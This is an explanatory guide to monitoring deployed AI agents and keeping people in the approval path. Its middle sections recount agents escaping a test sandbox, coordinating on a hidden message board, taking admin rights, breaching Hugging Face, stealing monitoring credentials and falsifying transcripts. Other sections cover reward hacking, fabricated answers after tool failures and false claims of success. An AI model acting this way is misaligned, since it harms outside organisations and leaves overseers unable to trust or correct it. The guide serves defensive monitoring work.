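# Monitoring deployed AI agents and keeping a person in the approval path

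## What it means to monitor an agent and to approve its actions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, choosing each step itself instead of following a fixed script. It can, for example, look up an order, issue a refund, edit a file or delete a database record. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office work, but an agent that can do this work can also do damage nobody asked for. Monitoring means observing what the agent does, as it acts or afterwards. Approval means holding an action until a person or an automatic reviewer allows it.

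Both tasks fall largely to the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, which is often not the company that built the model. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on how people take part in AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) take the distinction between providers and deployers from the European Union's AI Act. A provider develops a system or places it on the market, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. A shop that runs a refund agent on another company's model is a deployer. It knows its refund policy and customers, which the model's developer generally does not.

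### One task, from instruction to report

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each receipt photo, extract the amount and vendor, pick an expense category and submit the claim through the company's system. It then works through these steps. Each submission is a tool call, a request by the agent to outside software, and the agent reads the result of each call before deciding on the next. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap that the agent does not know, the agent may pause and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the employee agrees, the agent reads the policy, adjusts its plan and continues. It reports back when the work is done.

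The trace is the stored record of all this, with the instructions, tool calls, results, approvals and outcome in order. It includes the agent's closing report, but the tool results are better evidence of what happened because they come from other software, while the agent wrote the report itself. The expense system is better evidence still, because a reviewer can check there whether the claim exists.

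Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, which supplies the reasoning; the harness, which is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars; the tools; and the environment, which is the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. A deployer can rarely alter the model but can usually influence the other three parts, and a good model with an overly broad set of tools can still do harm.

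### Observing an action and holding it

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring broadly as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. According to the report, tests before release cannot replace monitoring because they mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, and because a model may behave differently on two occasions when given the same input. In this section, a monitor is any check, by a rule, a model or a person, for wrong behaviour in an agent's actions or traces.

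An approval gate blocks an action until a person or an automatic reviewer allows it. Baum and Laux contrast a person who acts as a "gate" with one who acts as a "switch". If the person does nothing, a refund issued by an agent stays unpaid behind a gate but goes out under a switch, where the person only supervises and can interrupt. A screen that gives a supervisor thirty seconds to veto a payment may look much like an approval screen, but it is a switch because the payment goes through if the supervisor doesn't respond.

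Supervision also varies in timing. Someone watching a live dashboard can stop an action as it happens, while reading last week's logs only allows changes to how the agent handles later cases. Baum and Laux draw the line at the moment an output takes effect, not after a fixed amount of time, so a clerk who reads the day's refunds at five o'clock can still stop a wrong one if the bank transfers leave at six. A deployer can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum refund, and revise them with experience. If an agent takes an irreversible step before asking for approval, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

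What a person approves matters as much as when they approve it. A person who approves only a plan ("submit these eleven receipts") cannot catch a mistyped amount in the seventh receipt, while a person who sees every tool call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that users click by reflex. That is plausible, but the figure alone cannot establish it because, as Anthropic concedes, most of the requests are probably for harmless commands.

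*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval gate provides no oversight if people approve actions routinely. Baum and Laux would still call it a gate, because the action waits for the click. But they distinguish a person's causal position from the information, ability and authority needed to make that position useful, and the two papers agree on that point.

Practice is moving from approving each action towards supervising the agent as it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from an Anthropic study that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions.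 Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study that, with experience, users stop approving each step and interrupt more often during complex tasks. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for individual and team subscribers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts users into operators, collaborators, consultants, approvers and observers, treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every action.

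### Why failures are often silent

Agents mostly fail without the crashes or error codes that usually alert engineers to failures in ordinary software. A post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), based on months of running agents, describes them looping, running up costs and producing plausible output that is subtly wrong. A silent failure is a wrong result or action that raises no technical error and looks like success.

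The simplest case is a tool call that runs correctly but should not have been made. A payment system that receives a valid instruction to refund $60 pays out $60, whether or not the customer was owed anything. A tool can also return bad data without raising an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks on real files and databases and broke one of the tools in each run. In one case, a file read returned only half the rows, with no error message. The agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Across 2,100 such runs, the share that ended with a wrong answer stated as fact ranged from 6% to 26%, depending on the agent.

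How often agents fabricated answers depended heavily on the type of fault. They did so in 38% of runs with partial data and in 15% of runs where the system refused access outright. In 78% of the runs where access was refused, the agent admitted that it had no result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern. Agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, and the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. So agents are fairly honest about failures they can detect. These rates apply to runs with a broken tool, and neither experiment measures how often tools break in ordinary use.

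An agent may also report an action that never took place. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs with simulated customers. Of the tasks that agents failed, 47% in retail and 45% in airlines ended with a false claim of success, or roughly one in ten of all runs in those two fields. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, 3% of failed tasks ended this way. Advani does not attribute the whole difference to this checking, because only one such setting was available.

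An agent can cause harm that its user never sees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the job had belonged to a colleague and the deletion had gone through, the user would have seen a successful cancellation, and the colleague would have discovered the loss later, perhaps the next morning. Time to detection is the time from the first wrong action until the responsible organisation recognises it.

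A deployer may see errors without noticing that they have increased. To notice an increase, it needs a baseline, meaning the rates of errors, refusals and unusual actions measured before launch. In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code had got worse, and three separate product changes turned out to be the cause. But Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and that internal tests did not reproduce the faults. The company had described the same difficulty in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A deployer with no measurements has little chance of noticing a decline that a developer can miss despite constant testing.

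*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents one long-running personal assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks. People caught roughly 70% of its silent failures by reading its output, while the automated checks kept passing during most incidents. The proportion may well differ in other systems.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's account of its automatic reviewer lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

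In *overeager behaviour*, the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, such as using a password it happened to find or deleting something that was in the way. *Honest mistakes* happen when the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this last cause in practice, and it tuned its reviewer for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

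Public records of incidents support that emphasis, but only if one separates actual harm from demonstrated attacks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) distinguishes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database on the Replit platform, which was a real loss, from research showing that a crafted email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which established that an attack was feasible. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of agent incidents, prompt injections made up 76 of 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of 72 incidents in the wild. Of those 72 incidents, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes in the wild were actions on the wrong target (23), what the catalogue calls unchecked authority (21), and agents overreaching their goal (10).

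These counts include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Successful attackers and embarrassed deployers both have reasons to hide incidents, and a mistake that raises no error may go unnoticed. The 2 in 72 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the true share of injection attacks. It still seems safe to say that ordinary error accounts for a large part of the harm. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) adds experimental support. It found that when agents trained to be helpful ran into everyday errors in their environment, they drifted into unguided exploration that included unsafe actions.

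The line between a mistake and misalignment is less clear than the list suggests. In July 2026 Anthropic described a set of incidents during security tests as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that by September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. The explanation changed even though nobody disputed what the agents had done. A deployer can seldom determine which explanation is right, and does not need to before stopping a wrong payment. Anthropic's defence against all four causes is to block the action.

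### A refund agent in figures

In this invented example, an online shop's agent decides 10,000 refund requests a day. The average request is for $60, so the requests total $600,000 a day. The agent gets 0.5% of its decisions wrong, or 50 a day, which misdirects $3,000 if those requests are of average size. One request in a hundred, or 100 a day, is for more than $500. A human reviewer costs $25 an hour and needs three minutes per request, so each review costs $1.25.

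Having a person approve every refund would take 500 hours and cost $12,500 a day. Even if the reviewers caught every error, the review would cost more than four times what it saved. The shop therefore has to choose which refunds to hold for approval and use monitoring to find errors in the rest.

Any reviewer or monitor will make two kinds of mistakes. The miss rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that it lets through, of which there are 50 a day in this example. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks, of which there are 9,950 a day. Because harmless actions are far more common, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms a day, about twice the number of wrong or dangerous actions.

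The 0.5% error rate is the shop's baseline. Even if the shop could count every error, the daily total would not be exactly 50. If errors occur independently, the total will fall between about 36 and 64 on 19 days out of 20 through chance alone. A single day with 60 errors therefore means very little, but an average of 60 a day over a month almost certainly means that something has changed. The shop can't recognize such a change unless it has measured its baseline.

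The shop can limit its losses from a bad start with a staged release, in which it launches the agent on a small share of requests and increases that share only if the measured results are good enough. If the true error rate were 5%, the agent would make 500 wrong decisions a day at full volume, but 25 if it handled one request in twenty. The monitoring owner has to read these results and be able to halt the expansion. This is a named person who is responsible for monitoring the agent and has the authority and budget to act on what the monitoring shows.

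## How failures went unseen or unanswered in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in a closed test environment. They escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass the exercises. OpenAI had received several warnings in the preceding weeks, but Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did.

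The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, which dates many of the events to the minute. OpenAI is describing its own failure, and outsiders have checked only part of its account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and July 13. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation or see its report before publication. The evidence for when staff noticed something and what they decided therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

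### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. For many tasks it gave the agents no internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted service that the agents shared. On May 12 an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26 agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access, but OpenAI describes no action that followed.

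The first automatic alert came on June 27, a day after agents gave themselves administrator rights in Artifactory. A security tool had detected a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to agents working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

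Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use of Artifactory took it down, and a second alert followed on July 5. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that an intruder had administrator rights. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

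The agents set up a new message board the same day. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests linked to internal Artifactory accounts. On July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on July 21.

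| Signal at OpenAI | Date | Timing relative to the first compromise of Hugging Face (July 11) | Days until OpenAI made the connection (July 20) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | about May 26 | 46 days before | 55 | No recorded action |
| Alert about a port sweep | June 27 | 14 days before | 23 | The run continues |
| Alert after Artifactory fails | July 5 | 6 days before | 15 | Partial repairs, then tests resume |
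| Alert about unusual account activity | July 19 | 8 days after | 1 | Staff begin stopping the tests |

### What the delays measure

The 55 days from the first observation and the 23 days from the first alert both start with misconduct that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so they are best read as time in which OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion. The closest measure of how long the intrusion itself took to detect is the eight days from July 11 to the July 19 alert, or nine days if counted to when OpenAI recognised what had happened.

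It was partly luck that the delay was only eight days. The July 19 alert concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says that attack played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the tool would have had no such attack to report. OpenAI might still have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

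An eight-day delay is long compared with the speed of the attack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Someone who read the logs every morning could have missed most of it. The alert, at 12:03 on July 19, didn't end the activity at once. At 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account.

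Suppose the error rate of the refund agent introduced earlier rises from 0.5% to 5% at full volume and nobody notices. The shop then makes 450 more wrong decisions a day, worth $27,000. These additional errors total $216,000 after eight days, $621,000 after 23 days and almost $1.5 million after 55 days, though the shop may recover some of that money.

### Signs that OpenAI had recorded but not read

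Some of the evidence was older than any of these warnings. The earliest known file that agents wrote to Artifactory dates from April 20. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the agents' actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) in millions of training and test runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task during one training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion. Agents also increasingly shared data with each other without permission during a training run that contributed to this model.

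These were silent failures because the scores counted them as successes. In one case OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward for a correct solution. Training then made such behaviour more likely. A team that looked only at scores would have thought the model was getting better at its tasks.

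OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. These findings suggest an easy first step for monitoring, which is to check runs in which an agent keeps working on a task that no agent has ever completed. However, the pattern comes from a single set of hacking exercises and may be weaker where tasks are easier.

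### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

Three faults contributed to the delay, and a deployer would need a different remedy for each. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards, people who saw a signal did not pass it on to the people who later needed it, and staff let a run continue after an alert.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on July 21, that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. This explanation is reasonable for safeguards that block actions, because testers learn little about whether a model could break in if it refuses to try.

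The same argument does not apply to safeguards that only observe. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used monitors that read the chain of thought on many training runs and on most of its internal programming work, but not on these tests. A monitor that alerts a person without interfering with the agent would not have affected the measurement. Similarly, a shop that lifts its refund limit in a trial to see what the agent does without one can still monitor every refund.

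Citing Reuters, The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default, and that the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. It also reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI ran the models without the usual guardrails because it assumed they would stay inside the sandbox. If so, a sandbox failure was enough to leave neither protection in place. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on each other.

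Monitoring systems also need protection from the agents they observe. The agents that read OpenAI's stored secrets on July 19 obtained credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised that day's alert. The Decoder, citing Reuters, also reports a claim that models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests. OpenAI's technical report describes no such case in its account of the weeks before the intrusion, so the claim has weaker support than the dated events.

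### A signal that did not reach the responders

Press accounts tend to say that OpenAI knew in late May. OpenAI says, more narrowly, that an internal team saw some of the activity, but that the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 were not aware of the message board or its significance. Both accounts can be accurate, because someone in the company had the information but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not.

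The responders on July 5 treated the incident as a software compromise, so they closed the flaw, removed shared credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. But OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet, and erasing the notes didn't change what the model had learned. A responder who knew how the agents had been behaving since May would have had reason to doubt that the repair was enough.

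OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Deployers can make the same mistake with ordinary faults. If a refund agent pays a customer twice because it misread the order history, a payments team may fix the duplicate transaction and close the case while the agent keeps misreading order histories.

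Better communication might not have been enough. The responders to the June 27 alert had identified the message board and still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much weight the early signals deserved. It wrote in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary of the same day that they should have. It is hard to dispute that the June alert should have done so, since it had already reached people with the authority to recommend a stop.

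### An alert that staff did not act on

Detection worked on June 27. A tool raised an alert, and people investigated it the same day and correctly identified the source. The weak point was the decision that followed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the test. That criticism is fair for July 8 to July 19, when OpenAI's report records no alerts, but it doesn't describe what happened in June.

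OpenAI does not explain the advice to continue. One likely reason is that signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. A security tool that monitors such a test will mostly flag activity the researchers asked for, and staff who see many harmless alerts come to expect the next one to be harmless. The refund shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, since even a low false alarm rate gives it more false alarms than real errors.

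Asking what the agents were attacking would have been more useful on June 27. Attacks were expected, but ExploitGym gave the agents particular programs to break into, and Artifactory was not one of them. A responder can check a target against a written list of permitted systems without guessing what the agent intended. Under the rule OpenAI has since adopted, responders must pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had counted as severe, this rule would have stopped the run, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

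An older example of an unanswered warning comes from automated trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described it in an October 2013 order against Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm. Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and an obsolete function remained on it. On August 1, 2012, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

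Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, while OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the first compromise of Hugging Face. The people who received Knight's emails had no instruction to treat them as warnings, so a rule that turned such messages into alerts might have prevented the loss. OpenAI's staff did treat the port sweep as an alert, but they had no rule for what to do next.

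### Whether the production safeguards would have worked

OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its released products would have detected the activity. It made this claim after the incident, based on tests it ran itself, and the claim covers four things.

The first safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into allowed and forbidden. According to OpenAI, they would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But the exercises consist of hacking, so the classifiers would also have flagged agents that stayed within the test's limits. The result is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise an agent that exceeds its task.

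OpenAI also measured how often a model attacked systems outside the exercise when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. If it holds up, this result shows that such attacks can be made much rarer, but not that anyone would have noticed the remaining ones.

In Codex, OpenAI's programming product, a second model can review risky tool calls before they take effect. OpenAI applied this reviewer to a set of recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate for these runs. A reviewer that flagged nearly every action would also have caught most of the dangerous ones, but staff might well have ignored its warnings after a week.

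OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. During the investigation, however, the company improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current system includes those improvements, it was tested on an incident that had been used to tune it, and a different incident would be a fairer test. A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and people had received the June alert as well.

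None of the four points has outside confirmation, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the claims in OpenAI's report. They did find that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. The falsified transcripts give deployers a reason to store traces where the agent cannot write to them.

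### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before the organisation running the agents did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery to a system that uses a language model to separate suspicious security signals from daily noise. A combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first Hugging Face server leaked confidential data at 04:38 on July 11, so the intrusion continued for about 58 hours after that.

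Hugging Face's response had gaps as well. Most of those hours fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Hugging Face could see the damage but couldn't tell where it came from, and OpenAI hadn't connected its records of the agents to that damage. The two companies had to compare credentials and addresses before either could be confident of the source. A deployer whose agent can reach other people's systems may first hear of a problem from the owner of one of those systems, so it needs a contact address where someone reads such reports.

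On July 30, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. These appear to be the incidents mentioned earlier, whose explanation the company later revised. The earliest breach therefore happened at least three months before the disclosure, though the disclosure date does not show when Anthropic first noticed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that both Anthropic and Meta reported intrusions by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing is consistent with companies searching their old records once they knew what to look for, but it does not prove that they did.

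In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access reportedly took place on June 18, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10. If those dates are right, the government learned of the access 84 days after it happened, with at least 44 days passing before OpenAI knew and at least ten more before the government did. The dates alone don't establish who noticed the access first, or how. A deployer should record both when it recognized a fault and when it told the people affected, because a fast monitor shortens only the time to recognition.

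The OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions happened in tests, with safeguards reduced or the environment wrongly configured, and some of the models were never meant for release. So they are a poor guide to how often a shop's refund agent will misbehave. The organisational mistakes are more relevant to other companies, because any company can leave an alert unanswered or fail to pass an observation to the right team.

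The recorded delays are also likely shorter than the true average. The record includes only failures that someone has found, so it leaves out those that are taking the longest to find. An intrusion that began on July 11 and took a hundred days to find would still have been unknown in early October.

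## What to set up and measure before launch

OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert on the day it arrived, but they had no rule for when to stop the run. A deployer can write such rules before launch, while mistakes still do little harm. It first lists the possible failures to work out what evidence it has to keep. It can then use that evidence to count errors and judge how quickly the agent can take over real work.

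### Failures, severities and evidence

The list of possible failures should start from everything the agent's tools let it do, including actions its instructions forbid. The hypothetical refund agent can read customer records, write to customers, and issue or refuse refunds. The shop rates the severity of each possible failure by how much harm the action would do if it took effect and whether the shop could undo it.

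| Failure | Severity | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending one customer's details to another | Critical | Outgoing messages, compared with the records the agent read |
| Paying an account unconnected with the order | Critical | Payment ledger, matched against the order system |
| Paying a refund that the shop does not owe | High above $500, otherwise medium | A reviewer's fresh decision from the order and the policy |
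| Paying twice | Medium | Two payments for one order in the ledger |
| Refusing a refund that the shop owes | Medium | A reviewer's fresh decision, or a complaint |
| Announcing a refund that the agent never issued | Medium | The agent's message, compared with the ledger |
| Repeating a call without progress | Low | Number of calls and cost per case |

Filling in the last column exposes gaps in the evidence. A simple rule can find two payments for one order, but an undeserved refund may match a real order and go to the right customer. The ledger then looks normal, so someone has to decide the case again to find the error. A wrongful refusal leaves no payment to inspect. Where the shop has no evidence for a failure, it can start collecting some or remove the tool that makes the failure possible.

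### What the trace should contain

The shop must choose what to record before the first run, because it can't recover details it didn't store. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software, maintains a set of field names for generative AI called semantic conventions. The example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows an agent's run as a tree, with one record for the whole run and, beneath it, one for each model call and tool call.

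OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields that software can record. Two companion documents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, specify which ones it should record by default. Opt-in fields stay empty until the deployer turns them on.

| Question about a refund | Field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent handled it, in which version? | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes, if available |
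| Which conversation did it belong to? | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Yes, if available |
| Which model did the shop request, and which one answered? | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, if available |
| What instructions did the agent have? | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No, opt-in |
| What did the customer and the agent write? | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No, opt-in |
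| Which tool did the agent call? | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Yes, if available |
| For which order and what amount? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No, opt-in |
| What did the tool return? | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No, opt-in |
| Did the call raise an error? | `error.type` | Yes, if it did |
| How much text did the model process? | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Yes |
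| Did a later check find the decision correct? | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | Only if the deployer runs such a check |
| Who approved the call? | None | No |

With the default settings, the trace of an undeserved $600 refund shows that the agent called the refund tool, that no error occurred and how long the call took. It omits the amount, the order number and the customer's message. Such a trace helps an engineer find a slow or broken tool but is little help in finding silent failures.

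The conventions leave this content out because it is often bulky and sensitive. They give deployers three options: record no content, store it in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, because the deployer can then restrict who reads customers' messages without locking engineers out of the rest of the trace. Separate storage can also reduce how much information is lost to sampling, the common practice of keeping only a fraction of traces to save money. If the shop kept 5% of its traces, it could reconstruct only two or three of the day's 50 wrong decisions. Under the conventions, a function that uploads content should run whether or not sampling keeps the trace.

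TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company newsletter, points out that the conventions have no field for a person's approval and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. The official list confirms this. The shop therefore has to add its own fields for the reviewer's name, the decision, the time, what the reviewer saw, and the ID and arguments of the approved call. The arguments matter because an agent might get approval for $60 and then send a call for $600, and a trace that recorded only "approved" and "paid" would not show the mismatch.

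CNCF recommends a separate audit record that software can add to but not alter, with passwords and personal data removed before storage. It also advises sending traces in the background, so that the agent keeps working if the trace storage fails. That is sensible for data that engineers use to find faults. For payments, the shop should probably let the refund tool pay only after it has written the audit entry, so that no refund goes out if the audit storage fails.

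The field names may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development" and had made no official release from that repository by August 21. Wang advises deployers to adopt them but keep track of the version. Names have changed before; for example, `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` became `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. An alert that still used the old name after an update would receive no data and might never go off again.

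Software can check for this. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents write the recording code for new frameworks and check the resulting data against the conventions with a tool called Weaver. Engineers review the code. A shop could run a similar check before each update. It may not have to write all the recording code either. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public test in October of a feature that exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format. But the refund tool is the shop's own software, and the conventions leave developers to add recording for any tool that automatic recording doesn't cover.

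### Running the agent on real cases without effects

Once traces work, the shop can give the agent real requests while its staff continue to decide them. The agent gets a stand-in for the refund tool that accepts the same call, records it and returns a plausible confirmation without paying anything. The recorded refund also has to appear if the agent looks up the order again. Otherwise, the agent might issue another refund, and the shop would count a duplicate that its own test had caused.

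Telling the agent not to make payments is too weak a safeguard. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, and Anthropic's models reached real organisations from misconfigured tests. During the trial, the agent should have no credentials for the payment system or outgoing email, and someone should check the ledger for payments that the staff did not make.

The staff's decisions are a useful comparison, though some will be wrong. Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 200 of 6,000 requests. A second reviewer, who doesn't know which decision came from the agent, can settle those cases for $250. The comparison can't reveal cases where the agent and the staff made the same mistake, so the reviewer should also decide a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

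Conversations are harder to test this way. If the agent asks for a photo of the damaged item, it gets no answer, because the customer is writing to the staff. Simulated customers can provide some of the missing replies.

### Measuring the baseline

Suppose reviewers check 300 of the agent's decisions and find no error. The true error rate may still be as high as about 1%.

To see why, call the unknown error rate *p*. The agent decides one case correctly with probability 1 − *p* and, if the cases are independent, all 300 correctly with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

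(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1% error rate means 100 wrong refunds.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero, and stated it for series of more than 30 patients (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). A note from the University of York uses a stricter convention, allowing a 2.5% chance instead of 5%, which raises the limit for 300 clean trials to about 1.2%.

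A trial can easily miss errors altogether. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, the same formula puts the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row at 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. The shop would need about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

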